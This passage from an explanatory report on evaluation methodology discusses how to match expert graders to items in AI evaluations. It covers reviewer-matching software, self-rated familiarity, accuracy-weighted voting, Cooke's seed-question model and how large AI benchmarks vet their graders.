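The third system, P2R, comes from *Beyond Paper-to-Paper* (Pan, Ning and colleagues, 2026). It describes papers and reviewers separately by topic, method and application, so it can detect when a reviewer works on the right topic but only proves theorems, while the paper reports experiments. After a first search, a language model scores the 15 best candidates from several points of view, such as a theorist's and an applications specialist's.

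P2R's results aren't comparable with the table above, because its developers used different data and counted how many of the top five or ten suggestions were good. On 34 papers from the 2006 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, 33.4% of P2R's top five suggestions were reviewers whom outside judges had labeled very relevant. The figure was 22.9% for word overlap, 25.3% for SPECTER and 28.2% for Chain-of-Factors, the best earlier system. P2R's lead over Chain-of-Factors amounts to about nine more very relevant reviewers among 170 suggestions. P2R chose among only about a dozen labeled candidates per paper, which is much easier than searching a whole conference's reviewers.

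A second dataset may favor P2R's design. Its labels come from the overlap between the topic lists attached to papers and reviewers, and P2R also scores reviewers by comparing lists. When the developers replaced P2R's lists with free-form descriptions, performance fell by 6.6 points on this dataset but by less than one point on the other two. Separate lists may therefore help mainly when the labels also come from comparing lists.

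Results on one kind of label also may not carry over to another. Chain-of-Factors was the strongest method compared with P2R on third-party labels, but in Yang's tests on self-ratings it did worse on average than SPECTER and barely better than word overlap. An organizer choosing between P2R and MERIT would have to test both on the same items and graders.

### Routing items in an AI evaluation

The assignment program needs almost no changes for AI evaluation. Items take the place of papers, and the conflict rule can keep people from grading items they wrote. The scores are harder to adapt, because conference software is designed for long documents and reviewers who publish.

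Matching works poorly with titles alone, and an exam question may be no longer than a paper's title. Stelmakh and colleagues used an error score that counts mistakes more heavily when the reviewer's two ratings are further apart. A perfect method scores 0, and one that gives every paper the same score gets 0.5. Word overlap had an error of 0.33 with titles alone, 0.27 with abstracts added and 0.24 with full texts, although the last improvement could be due to chance.

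A question such as "Should we consider a defibrillator for this patient?" would therefore be hard to assign to the right grader. It looks like general cardiology, and only the patient's record shows that the subject is LMNA. Organizers should choose graders based on the whole record, plus the answer key and written solution if they exist. They could also have a language model list the expertise the item requires, as MERIT does, and ask a specialist to correct the list.

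The matching text should exclude the AI system's answer. In the LMNA example, the wrong answer discusses the 35% rule, the part of the subject a general cardiologist knows best. Including that answer could send the item to a general cardiologist, who is likely to accept the mistake. It could also send two systems' answers to the same question to different graders, which would make the systems harder to compare.

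Graders with few publications pose a different problem. In Stelmakh's tests, matching by word overlap stopped improving once a reviewer's profile included about eight recent papers, and many doctoral students have fewer. Liu and colleagues warn that RATE may be less reliable for people who have published little, and MERIT's training data excluded authors with fewer than three papers. A thesis, a list of courses taught or a short description of recent projects could substitute for the missing papers. But all the accuracy figures above come from published researchers, so an organizer should test these substitutes on a few graders whose expertise is well known.

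Publications are least useful for judging clinical skill. A cardiologist who treats LMNA carriers every week may never have written a paper about them, and so would get a text score of zero. A biologist who studies the gene in mice could get a very high score without being able to decide whether a patient needs a defibrillator. Separating topics from applications, as P2R does, might catch the error with the biologist. Avoiding the error with the cardiologist requires other information, such as specialist training, the type of clinic or the number of patients treated with each condition.

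RATE's profiles could include such records by repeating a keyword for every ten patients instead of for every paper. The professional registry that Feng's team used is easier to check, but its categories are too broad for this. Whatever the source, if a clinician has no papers, their text score should be marked as missing, not zero. Otherwise the program will pass over some of the best graders for clinical items.

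Bids also call for caution. If graders earn a fixed fee per item, they have a reason to bid for the quick ones, and under AAAI's formula an eager bid can easily outweigh a better match. It would be safer to let graders decline items they can't judge but not choose the ones they want.

Even with good scores, the program can hide a shortage of specialists. Suppose an evaluation has 300 items that need three grades each, and 45 graders who can each judge 20 items. That is exactly enough for the 900 grades required. But 30 of the items, needing 90 grades, are about inherited heart disease, and the only two specialists in it can supply just 40. The program will give the other 50 to people outside the subfield, and the average score may still look excellent because the other 270 items are well matched. An organizer should look at the scores for each item, starting with the lowest. Someone who knows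 the subject should check those assignments, especially for items that cross disciplines, where Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, warn that shared keywords can be misleading.

Finally, AI evaluations could randomize assignments, as the conferences did. If an organizer randomly assigns some items to graders whose expertise is further from the subject, and already knows whether some of the answers are right or wrong, they could use Saveski's weights to estimate how accurate the grades would have been under a looser or stricter matching rule.

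## Self-rated familiarity in judging AI-written research ideas

Researchers test matching software by how well it predicts people's ratings of their own expertise. Those ratings help an organizer choose graders only if people who say they know a topic well also judge it more accurately. Two linked studies of AI-written research ideas collected such ratings, and the second also tracked how some of the ideas worked out.

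### Blind reviews of human and AI ideas

In the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, to propose new ways of prompting language models. Each researcher chose one of seven topics, such as factual accuracy or computer code. A system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a proposal on the same topic, and Si picked another set of AI proposals by hand. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small check, experts did no better than chance at identifying which ones people had written.

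Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews. Each named two preferred topics, and the organizers randomly gave them two to seven proposals on those topics. Reviewers rated their familiarity with the topic before reading a proposal and their confidence after scoring it:

| Rating | Familiarity with the topic | Confidence in the review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has never read about it | An educated guess |
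| 2 | Has read at least one paper | Quite likely misunderstood central parts |
| 3 | Has read several papers but published none | Fairly confident |
| 4 | Has co-authored a paper | Confident but not certain |
| 5 | Has co-authored several papers or led one | Absolutely certain and very familiar with the literature |

The upper levels of the familiarity scale are hard to claim falsely, because anyone can look up a reviewer's publications. The confidence scale is less clear because its top level requires both certainty and knowledge of the literature. A reviewer who was certain but did not know the literature well had no accurate option.

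Both ratings averaged 3.7. But the median familiarity was 3, so at least half of the reviews came from people who had never published on the topic, even though they had chosen it themselves.

The AI's proposals averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, Si's selection 5.81 and the human proposals 4.84. For overall quality, the AI's proposals averaged 4.85 and the human proposals 4.68, a difference that could easily be chance. Novelty judgments depend heavily on what a reviewer has read, and one reviewer praised an idea as "one that I have not heard of before." If reviewers who had published on a topic saw less novelty in the AI's proposals than other reviewers did, part of the AI's lead in novelty would reflect gaps in the reviewers' reading. The published analysis doesn't compare the two groups. Reviewers could search for earlier work, though, and 80 of the reviews linked to existing papers to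 show that an idea wasn't new.

Reviewers of the ideas agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers in two, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half's scores agreed. They did 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, agreed 71.9% of the time about papers on language models in 2024. Some of this gap could come from the number of reviews per item, since averages of more reviews agree better. But both groups' confidence averaged 3.7, so people judging ideas were as sure of themselves as people judging finished papers, despite agreeing much less often.

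The scores also depended heavily on the reviewer. In a statistical model of the overall scores, the variance between reviewers was about four times the variance between ideas (1.07 against 0.26).

### How the ideas worked out

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher received a random idea from a topic they preferred, spent an average of 103 hours on it and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight reviewers then wrote 181 blind reviews of the finished projects. The table gives average scores out of 10, where "effectiveness" means expected effectiveness before the experiments and observed effectiveness afterwards.

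| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance.

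Lucky first scores may explain part of the drop. The AI ideas in this sample first scored 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for AI ideas in the full study, so perhaps half a point of the 1.9-point fall was regression to the mean. The people who carried out the AI ideas don't seem to have been worse matched to their topics, since they rated their familiarity at 3.4 on average, compared with 2.9 for those who carried out human ideas. But they spent less time on the work (94 hours against 113), which may have hurt the results.

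The second group of reviewers was less familiar with the topics than the first, averaging 3.2 instead of 3.7, but it found more weaknesses, probably because it could see the experiments. A reviewer in the first study had complained that one idea's success was "pretty hard to predict", and more reading could not have supplied the missing result.

Other faults were already visible in the proposals. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, and another relied on two datasets that lacked the social information its experiments needed. A reviewer who had worked with such data would have had a good chance of noticing.

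The published results don't separate forecasts by familiarity, so they don't show whether reviewers who knew the topic better predicted outcomes more accurately. Reviewers as a whole predicted poorly. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after the idea was carried out was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none. With so few ideas, the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.3 for AI ideas and almost 0.6 for human ones. A few reviewers could also have predicted well even if most did not.

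Si and colleagues released the review scores from the first study. If the release includes the familiarity ratings, anyone could check whether reviewers who rated themselves more familiar with a topic forecast the later results more accurately. But only about 100 of the original reviews concern the 43 ideas, so this comparison would detect only a large difference between more and less familiar reviewers. Because the later scores are other reviewers' opinions, a fairer test of foresight would ask reviewers to predict a measurement, such as how far a method will beat an existing one on a named benchmark.

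### Do familiarity and confidence predict accuracy?

A grader's familiarity with a subject, rated before reading an item, can't reflect anything unusual about that item. Confidence rated after judging the item can, but it also depends on the grader's temperament. The grader's record, the share of earlier judgments that proved correct, is the only one of the three that measures accuracy directly.

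*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) tested whether raters' self-rated familiarity and confidence predicted whether they were correct. Among 384 expert ratings, the correlation with being correct was 0.013 for familiarity and 0.056 for confidence, and neither differed clearly from zero. Among 2,530 ratings by junior participants, the correlation for confidence was 0.095. This correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too weak to help much in choosing between two graders.

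The same figures show how common confident mistakes can be. People were almost as confident in their incorrect ratings as in their correct ones. The experts' confidence averaged 3.58 out of 5 on correct ratings, 3.46 on incorrect ones and 3.50 overall. These averages imply that only about a third of the experts' ratings were correct, and the juniors' averages imply about the same.

This is the most direct evidence available, but it concerns scientific taste. Familiarity may predict accuracy better when a question has a factual answer that a specialist would know. The correlation was also measured only among experts, so it doesn't show that a complete outsider would do as well.

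*Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) found that more confident reviewers gave slightly lower scores in 14,359 reviews from ICLR 2023, with a correlation of −0.115. This fits the grant studies, in which specialists were harsher but not necessarily more accurate. *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (2025) found that confident reviewers at AI conferences wrote more negative comments and discussed soundness more often, while unsure reviewers concentrated on clarity. This suggests that reviewers are sometimes unsure because a paper is badly written, not because they lack expertise.

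Agreement with other graders is only a rough substitute for a track record. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) had 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computing or AI compare pairs of AI-produced research reports. Two of these experts agreed 58% of the time. If one report in each pair was better and the experts made independent mistakes, each expert would have been right 70% of the time, because 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If they tended to make the same mistakes, their accuracy could be lower. Measuring agreement also makes a specialist look unreliable when they notice something the other graders missed.

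### Weighting graders by their accuracy

Suppose several graders judge whether an answer is right, and each has a known accuracy p. If they make mistakes independently, the best way to combine their votes is to give each one the weight

weight = log(p/(1 − p))

using the natural logarithm. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this result to Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in 1982.

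The rule comes from multiplying odds. A grader with p = 0.9 is nine times as likely to pass a right answer as a wrong one, so a pass from that grader multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 9. At p = 0.6, the factor is only 1.5. The factors for independent graders multiply, so their logarithms, which are the weights, add. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) proves that the side with the larger total weight is more likely to be right.

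| Accuracy p | Factor p/(1 − p) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

One grader with an accuracy of 0.9 therefore outweighs five at 0.6 who all disagree with that grader, since the five have a total weight of 2.03. Six graders at 0.6 have a total weight of 2.43 and outweigh the strong grader. Both decisions are close. If right and wrong answers are equally common, the strong grader is right in about 54% of disagreements with five weak graders, and six weak graders are right in about 56% of disagreements with the strong one.

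Weak graders can still improve a panel. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) gives an example in which a panel that includes weaker voters does better than its best member alone. The same happens with two graders who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time, if their votes are weighted. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time, because the weaker graders decide the result only when the two strong ones disagree. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time.

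The rule also assumes that a grader is equally good at passing right answers and rejecting wrong ones. If a grader passes right answers with probability s and rejects wrong ones with probability t, a pass should have the weight log(s/(1 − t)) and a rejection log(t/(1 − s)). The grader in the first section is lenient, with s = 0.9 and t = 0.6, so their rejection should have a weight of 1.79, more than twice the 0.81 for their pass.

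### When the accuracy comes from a self-rating

Using an inflated self-rating for p can make a panel less accurate than a simple vote. Suppose six graders are each right 60% of the time, but one claims to be right 90% of the time and the organizer believes it. That grader's weight of 2.20 outweighs the other five combined, so the panel always follows that grader and is right 60% of the time. With equal votes and a coin toss to break ties, it would be right 68% of the time.

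Specialists who underrate themselves make the weighting even less accurate. A specialist who is right 90% of the time but claims 75% gets a weight of 1.10, half that of the overconfident grader, but should count more than five times as much as that grader. Claims of near certainty are especially risky because the weight rises steeply as claimed accuracy approaches 100%. If an organizer treats "absolutely certain" as 99%, one such grader can outvote 11 others rated at 60%.

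Asking colleagues to rate each other causes a different error. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models a judge with accuracy q who estimates the accuracy of an expert, whose true accuracy is p, as qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). A judge with q = 0.7 would rate an expert at 0.9 as 0.66 and one at 0.6 as 0.54. The experts stay in the right order, but their log-odds weights shrink to 0.66 and 0.16, so five of the weaker graders would wrongly outvote the stronger one.

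Weighting graders by their average accuracy can fail, even if the average is correct, when most of them share a mistaken belief. Suppose general cardiologists judge 85% of all cardiology answers correctly, but only 30% of answers about LMNA carriers, because most of them apply the 35% rule. Three of them confidently pass the wrong answer about the defibrillator, with a total weight of 5.20. A specialist in inherited heart disease who is right 95% of the time rejects it but is outvoted, with a weight of only 2.94. On such items each generalist's weight should be −0.85, so their approval counts as evidence against the answer. They would probably also make the same mistake for the same reason, so their votes wouldn't be independent.

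These numbers are invented, but real majorities can be wrong too, like the retina specialists' vote that missed about half of the mild cases.

### Practical uses of self-ratings

Familiarity ratings are most useful for letting graders decline items they can't judge. An organizer can collect them before anyone has done much work, and people usually know when they have never read about a topic. When rating their familiarity, graders should see the question and the case but not the AI's answer, since a fluent answer may make the subject seem more familiar than it is. Declining also shouldn't cost graders money, so if they earn a fee only for items they accept, the organizer could offer them another item.

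The minimum familiarity required of graders should be low unless their records show that a higher one helps. On Si's scale, a minimum of 2 would have excluded only people who had never read about the topic. A minimum of 4 would have removed at least half of the reviews, and the correlation of 0.013 among social-science experts gives little reason to expect better judgments as a result. Some minimum still makes sense because GPQA's outsiders did far worse than its experts.

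Neither self-rating is good enough for weighting votes. Votes should count equally until the organizer has measured each grader's accuracy on items with known answers. Even then, a short record can mislead, because a grader who gets five out of five right has an estimated accuracy of 1 and an infinite weight. A simple correction is to add one imaginary right judgment and one wrong one, which gives an estimated accuracy of 6/7 and a weight of 1.79.

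It is reasonable to send low-confidence grades to a second reader, but this will miss many mistakes. The juniors' confidence was only 0.18 points lower on incorrect ratings than on correct ones. Organizers should also recheck items on which graders disagree and a random sample of the confident, unanimous grades, because a mistake that all the graders share would otherwise go unnoticed.

The familiarity rating can help decide what to do with a flagged item. If the first grader was unsure and didn't know the topic, the item should go to a grader who knows the topic better. If the first grader knew the topic well and was still unsure, the question may be ambiguous, and someone should check its wording before paying another specialist to grade it.

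## Testing experts with questions whose answers are known

A seed question has an answer that the organizer knows and the expert doesn't, so it measures the expert's accuracy directly. Seed questions come from structured expert elicitation, the practice of collecting experts' estimates for decisions about hard-to-measure risks such as volcanic eruptions. Researchers in that field have also tested whether an expert's reputation indicates accuracy.

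### Does reputation predict accuracy?

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) reports six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as public health, quarantine and frog biology. Some had worked in their field for 40 years, and others were near beginners. Participants described their backgrounds, then rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected themselves and each other to do on questions about the workshop's topic. They answered 5 to 10 factual questions, discussed them and answered again.

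Participants largely agreed about who the experts were. Their ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at 0.68 to 0.94. Colleagues also gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience, and in some workshops to people with more publications.

These ratings were poor predictors of accuracy. Their correlation with accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before the discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it. None of the 12 correlations was statistically significant.

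Burgman and colleagues conclude that experience and publication records are unreliable guides to accuracy. Their evidence is indirect, because the published tables compare accuracy only with colleagues' ratings. The groups were also small, and with 20 people a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. When the six workshops are pooled, the correlation is about 0.18 in favor of the higher-rated experts, both before and after discussion, and is close to significant. Reputation may therefore predict accuracy, but far too weakly to be used to choose between two people.

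Later studies tested credentials directly, with similar results. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* found no clear differences by title, employer or age among 76 participants, although the 54 who had published at least one paper or technical report judged their own uncertainty somewhat better than the other 22. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* found no link between people's education, publications or experience and how accurately they predicted whether research findings would hold up.

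A closer match can even introduce bias. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers forecast whether laboratory experiments would succeed when repeated. They gave at least a 75% chance of success in 63% of forecasts within their identified specialty, compared with 51% of the others. Their forecasts in their own specialty were slightly worse, though that difference could be chance. These researchers were more optimistic within their specialty, while the specialists in grant review were harsher than outsiders, so an organizer can't assume which way specialists will lean.

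### Cooke's classical model

In 1988, Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed the best-known way of scoring experts with seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain how this "classical model" works. The analyst first finds questions from the experts' field whose true values the experts don't know. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. The expert should think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low estimate, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 5% chance of being above the high one. The estimates divide the possible values into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

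The calibration score measures whether the true values fall in those intervals about as often as they should. Let N be the number of seed questions, sₖ the share of true values that fall in interval k, and pₖ the probability the expert gave that interval. The model calculates

T = 2N · Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

T is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they differ more. The calibration score C is the approximate chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large through bad luck.

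An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also scores how informative the ranges are:

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

Here rₖ is the share of the range of possible values that interval k covers. The model averages I over the seed questions. An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, and experts whose calibration is below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions.

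Suppose two cardiologists answer ten seed questions about inherited heart disease, each asking for a percentage. For simplicity, Expert A answers 25%, 50% and 75% every time, and Expert B answers 40%, 50% and 60%. Of the ten true values, one is below 25%, one is between 25% and 40%, three are between 40% and 50%, three between 50% and 60%, and two between 60% and 75%.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
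| True values below the low estimate | 1 | 2 |
| Between the low and middle estimates | 4 | 3 |
| Between the middle and high estimates | 5 | 3 |
| Above the high estimate | 0 | 2 |
| Calibration, C | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Information, I | 0.37 | 1.15 |
| C × I | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 68% | 32% |

Expert B's ranges are about three times as informative as Expert A's, but they missed the true value four times out of ten, when they should have missed about once. Expert A therefore gets about twice as much weight as Expert B. If the cutoff were above 0.10, Expert B would get no weight.

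Ten questions are a weak basis for these weights. If one true value had been 39% instead of 41%, Expert B's calibration would have fallen to 0.014 and their weight to 6%. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten seed questions can't show whether an expert is well calibrated. They estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

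### Do the weights work on other questions?

The classical model does very well on the questions that set its weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison in which it beat equal weighting in 44 of 45 studies. In a later set, described in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, performance-based weights did better in 32 of 33. But the 2022 paper points out that the earlier comparison used the same seed questions to set and judge the weights, and scored them with the model's own formula.

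A fairer test uses some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the panel. In 2014, Eggstaff and colleagues did this for 62 studies, trying every possible split. Performance weights still beat equal weights overall, although the weighted panels were less well calibrated on the questions left out. The advantage of performance weights grew when more questions were available to set them.

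An experiment with AI models also suggests that weights for a narrow subject need more data. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used Cooke's method to combine several models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. With five seed questions per subject, the combined answers were 85.85% correct, slightly below the 86.52% from a simpler "global" weighting. With 50 per subject, Cooke's method scored 87.42% and the global weighting 86.78%.

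A more basic objection is that seed questions may not resemble the real ones, and leaving out some seed questions doesn't address this. Seed questions need known answers, but organizations consult experts about things nobody has measured. Someone may be good at answering seed questions and bad at answering the real ones. Researchers can rarely check, because the true answers to the real questions seldom become known in time.

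The available evidence at least shows that seed questions should come from the experts' own field. In the 2022 paper, teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than its students on technical questions. Early research on the method found little difference between experienced and inexperienced people on general-knowledge questions. Likewise, in the LMNA example, questions about ordinary heart failure would do little to identify who knows the rule for carriers.

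Seed questions also have to be independent of each other. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that a well-calibrated expert can look badly calibrated if one unexpected event affects many of the true values. In three social-science studies, 18–21 related seed questions carried about as much information as 11–13 independent ones. Ten questions that all depend on one cardiology guideline would have the same problem, because they mostly test whether someone has read it.

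### How AI evaluations vet their graders

Some large AI evaluations describe in detail how they check experts' backgrounds. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI systems on work from 44 occupations. The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years of experience in the occupation (they averaged 14) and a record of recognition, promotion and management. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz.

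OpenAI recruited additional experts in each occupation to compare AI systems' work with a professional's without knowing which was which. It isn't clear whether these graders had to pass the same checks as the task writers. Two graders agreed 71% of the time. When other experts in the occupation reviewed a set of comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they judged its work better in 23% of their ratings. Some of this disagreement is a matter of taste, since graders also considered style and layout, but one experienced professional's verdict clearly wasn't enough on its own.

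*PRBench*, Scale AI's test in law and finance, moved toward matching experts by subfield. Its 182 experts had to pass résumé checks and qualification tests. Those in law needed a law degree, and those in finance needed a master's degree, a Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years of experience. Of the 25 topics, experts could write questions only on those that fitted their expertise. Matching by topic may still be too broad in law, because the questions cover 114 countries and a tax lawyer in Texas may not know French tax law.

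The kappa of 0.589 between PRBench's graders is weak evidence about whether this vetting worked, because the paper doesn't report how closely the graders' specialties matched the tasks. PRBench's criteria are also meant to contain all the information a grader needs, so the people who wrote the criteria supplied much of the necessary expertise.

| Check | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Degree or license | The person has trained for the profession |
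| Years of experience | The person has worked in it, perhaps in another subfield |
| Background check | The person's account of their career is true |
| Interview | Knowledge of the subfield, if the interviewer knows it too |
| Quiz | Knowledge of whatever the quiz covers |
| Limiting people to their own topics | A match as narrow as the list of topics |

A general cardiologist with 14 years of experience could honestly pass the first three checks and still apply the 35% rule to an LMNA carrier. These checks help exclude complete outsiders, but none tests whether someone can find mistakes in another person's answer.

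### Testing candidates on flawed answers

The most direct test is to have candidates grade AI answers that contain known, subtle errors from the subfield. An organizer could prepare it like this:

1. Collect AI answers from the subfield, both right and wrong. Real AI mistakes are better than invented ones because they are the kind the grader will meet.
2. Have two specialists who aren't candidates confirm which answers are right and where the others fail.
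3. Include errors that depend on different pieces of knowledge.
4. Mix the answers together without telling candidates how many are wrong, and ask for a reason with every rejection. Rejecting a wrong answer for a mistaken reason shouldn't count as finding the error.
5. Calculate the share of wrong answers the candidate accepted and, separately, the share of right answers the candidate rejected.

The two shares are 1 − t and 1 − s in the earlier formula for a measured success rate. Suppose two candidates each grade 20 right and 20 wrong answers, and then grade a system that is right 90% of the time:

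| | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Score reported for the system | 94% | 64% |

The candidates are equally accurate, but the second would badly underrate the system. That candidate could still usefully flag possible errors for another specialist to check, while the first would miss many errors.

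The two rates need separate measurements because an overall score could hide a weakness in finding errors. *Don't overthink it* studied people checking business process models, which are diagrams of how an organization does its work. High-performing experts did better than other participants on diagrams without errors, but they found errors no more often than weaker experts did. When the high performers were wrong, they were more likely to have missed an error.

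### How many seed items are enough?

A test needs about 40 seed items to distinguish a grader with an accuracy of 0.75 from one with 0.90. The table shows each grader's chance of passing tests of different lengths, assuming the items are independent and equally hard.

| Seed items | Correct judgments needed to pass | Grader at 0.75 passes | Grader at 0.90 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 24% | 74% |
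| 20 | 18 | 9% | 68% |
| 40 | 35 | 4% | 79% |
| 65 | 55 | 4% | 94% |

A ten-item test is especially weak when good graders are rare. If 80 of 100 candidates have an accuracy of 0.75 and 20 have an accuracy of 0.90, about 20 of the weaker candidates and 15 of the stronger ones will pass, so most of the people hired will be the weaker ones. With 40 items, about 16 of the stronger candidates would pass, but only about 3 of the weaker ones.

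Comparing two candidates takes more items than comparing one candidate with a fixed standard. If the two candidates' true accuracies were 0.75 and 0.90, each would have to judge about 100 items for the test to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

These numbers are for measuring one error rate. Measuring false acceptances and wrong rejections equally well would take about 40 wrong answers and 40 right ones, which may be more than are available in a narrow subfield. An organizer mainly concerned about false acceptances could use 40 wrong answers and 10 right ones, since 10 would still be enough to identify a candidate who rejects almost everything.

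### False credentials and undisclosed use of AI

Seed items also give some protection against false credentials. A background check can uncover an invented degree or job, but a specialist's name on an account doesn't prove that the specialist is doing the grading. The organizer should therefore hide a few new seed items among the real ones throughout the project. A sudden drop in accuracy is a reason to check who is doing the work.

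Agreement between graders is unlikely to reveal someone who secretly copies a chatbot's verdicts, because AI graders can agree with experts about as much as experts agree with each other. On PRBench, GPT-4.1's kappa with the experts was 0.605, slightly higher than the experts' kappa with each other. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other.

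A better check uses wrong answers that leading AI models accept but specialists reject. A grader who repeatedly accepts these answers may be copying an AI system or have the same gap in their knowledge. Either way, the organizer shouldn't rely on that person's grades for similar items. The set needs regular updates because newer models may recognize errors that older models missed.

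## Where one subfield ends and who grades items that cross several

Seed items can show whether someone can grade a subfield's answers, but the organizer first has to decide which items belong to that subfield. The evaluations and review systems described so far used six ways to draw this boundary, each with a different weakness.

| Boundary | Where it was used | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline | GPQA | An astrophysicist counts as a match for a question about semiconductors |
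| Registered medical specialty | The OpenEvidence study with matched graders | A registered cardiologist may never treat inherited disease |
| Subject keywords | The grant experiment on endocrine disease | Two people who study diabetes may not understand each other's methods |
| Areas or methods that people say they know | The virology tests | One person lists a technique after using it twice, while a more cautious one leaves it out |
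| Text similarity | Computer-science conferences | Some people practice a skill without publishing on it |
| Nomination by the author | First Proof | Authors can only suggest people they know of, who may share their assumptions |

Disciplines and registered specialties are the easiest labels to check, but nobody designed them to predict who can spot a mistake. More detailed labels don't necessarily help. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had eight language models choose up to five specialist roles for each of 190 difficult medical cases. The models used 696 different role names, largely because some names were more specific than others. Software that treated every name as a boundary might needlessly separate a "neurologist" from an "adult neurologist".

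### Topic, method and setting

A subfield's boundary can depend on what people study, how they study it or where they apply it. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* distinguishes the first two, noting that journals may choose reviewers for their knowledge of a paper's topic or its methods, while departmental reviewers may only know the general field.

Suppose a doctor at a small rural hospital asks an AI system about a 14-year-old LMNA carrier. The system cites the right guideline, estimates the patient's risk with a published formula, and recommends a heart MRI before any decision about a defibrillator. The answer has two faults. The formula's developers used data only from adults, and the nearest scanner has a three-month waiting list.

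A specialist who treats LMNA carriers at a university hospital matches the topic, but may trust the formula and assume the scan will happen within days. A statistician who develops risk formulas matches the method and would probably ask whether this formula applies to children, but may not know the guideline. A physician at another rural hospital matches the setting and would see the problem with the scan, but may be unable to judge the rest of the answer.

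Assigning items to graders by topic alone can leave out people whose expertise is in a method. Radiologists, for example, are experts in reading scans, whatever the disease. The models in Bokov's study included radiology 729 times in their 1,520 panels but made it the leading specialty only three times. An organizer who sent each case to its leading specialty would almost never choose a radiologist, even if the answer depended on a scan.

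People who work on the same topic can also disagree about methods. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) examined reviews of neuroscience manuscripts at *PLOS ONE*, a journal that asks reviewers to judge validity, not novelty or importance. The reviewers' agreement was only 0.19, about as low as at journals that also judge novelty. The study attributes this to competing schools of thought in neuroscience, which disagree about which methods produce legitimate claims. If so, two graders with the same topic keywords could reach opposite verdicts on an item because they belong to different schools.

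### How narrow a category should be

Narrower categories match graders more closely to the items but leave fewer graders in each category. According to *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016), the Australian Research Council, which funds research in all disciplines, divides research into 1,238 fields, including 12 in evolutionary biology alone. If 500 graders each belonged to one field at random, about two-thirds of the fields would have no grader, and fewer than 1% would have three. Real graders can often cover several neighboring fields, but even with only 36 medical specialties in the OpenEvidence study, the ratings from its 149 graders covered just 30.

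A boundary is useful if graders on either side of it differ in accuracy on the same items. To test one, an organizer could give both groups the same answers, some from each side of the boundary, with the correct verdicts already known. These results are invented:

| Graders | Accuracy on inherited heart disease | Accuracy on blocked arteries |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in inherited heart disease | 88% | 79% |
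| Specialists in blocked arteries | 71% | 87% |

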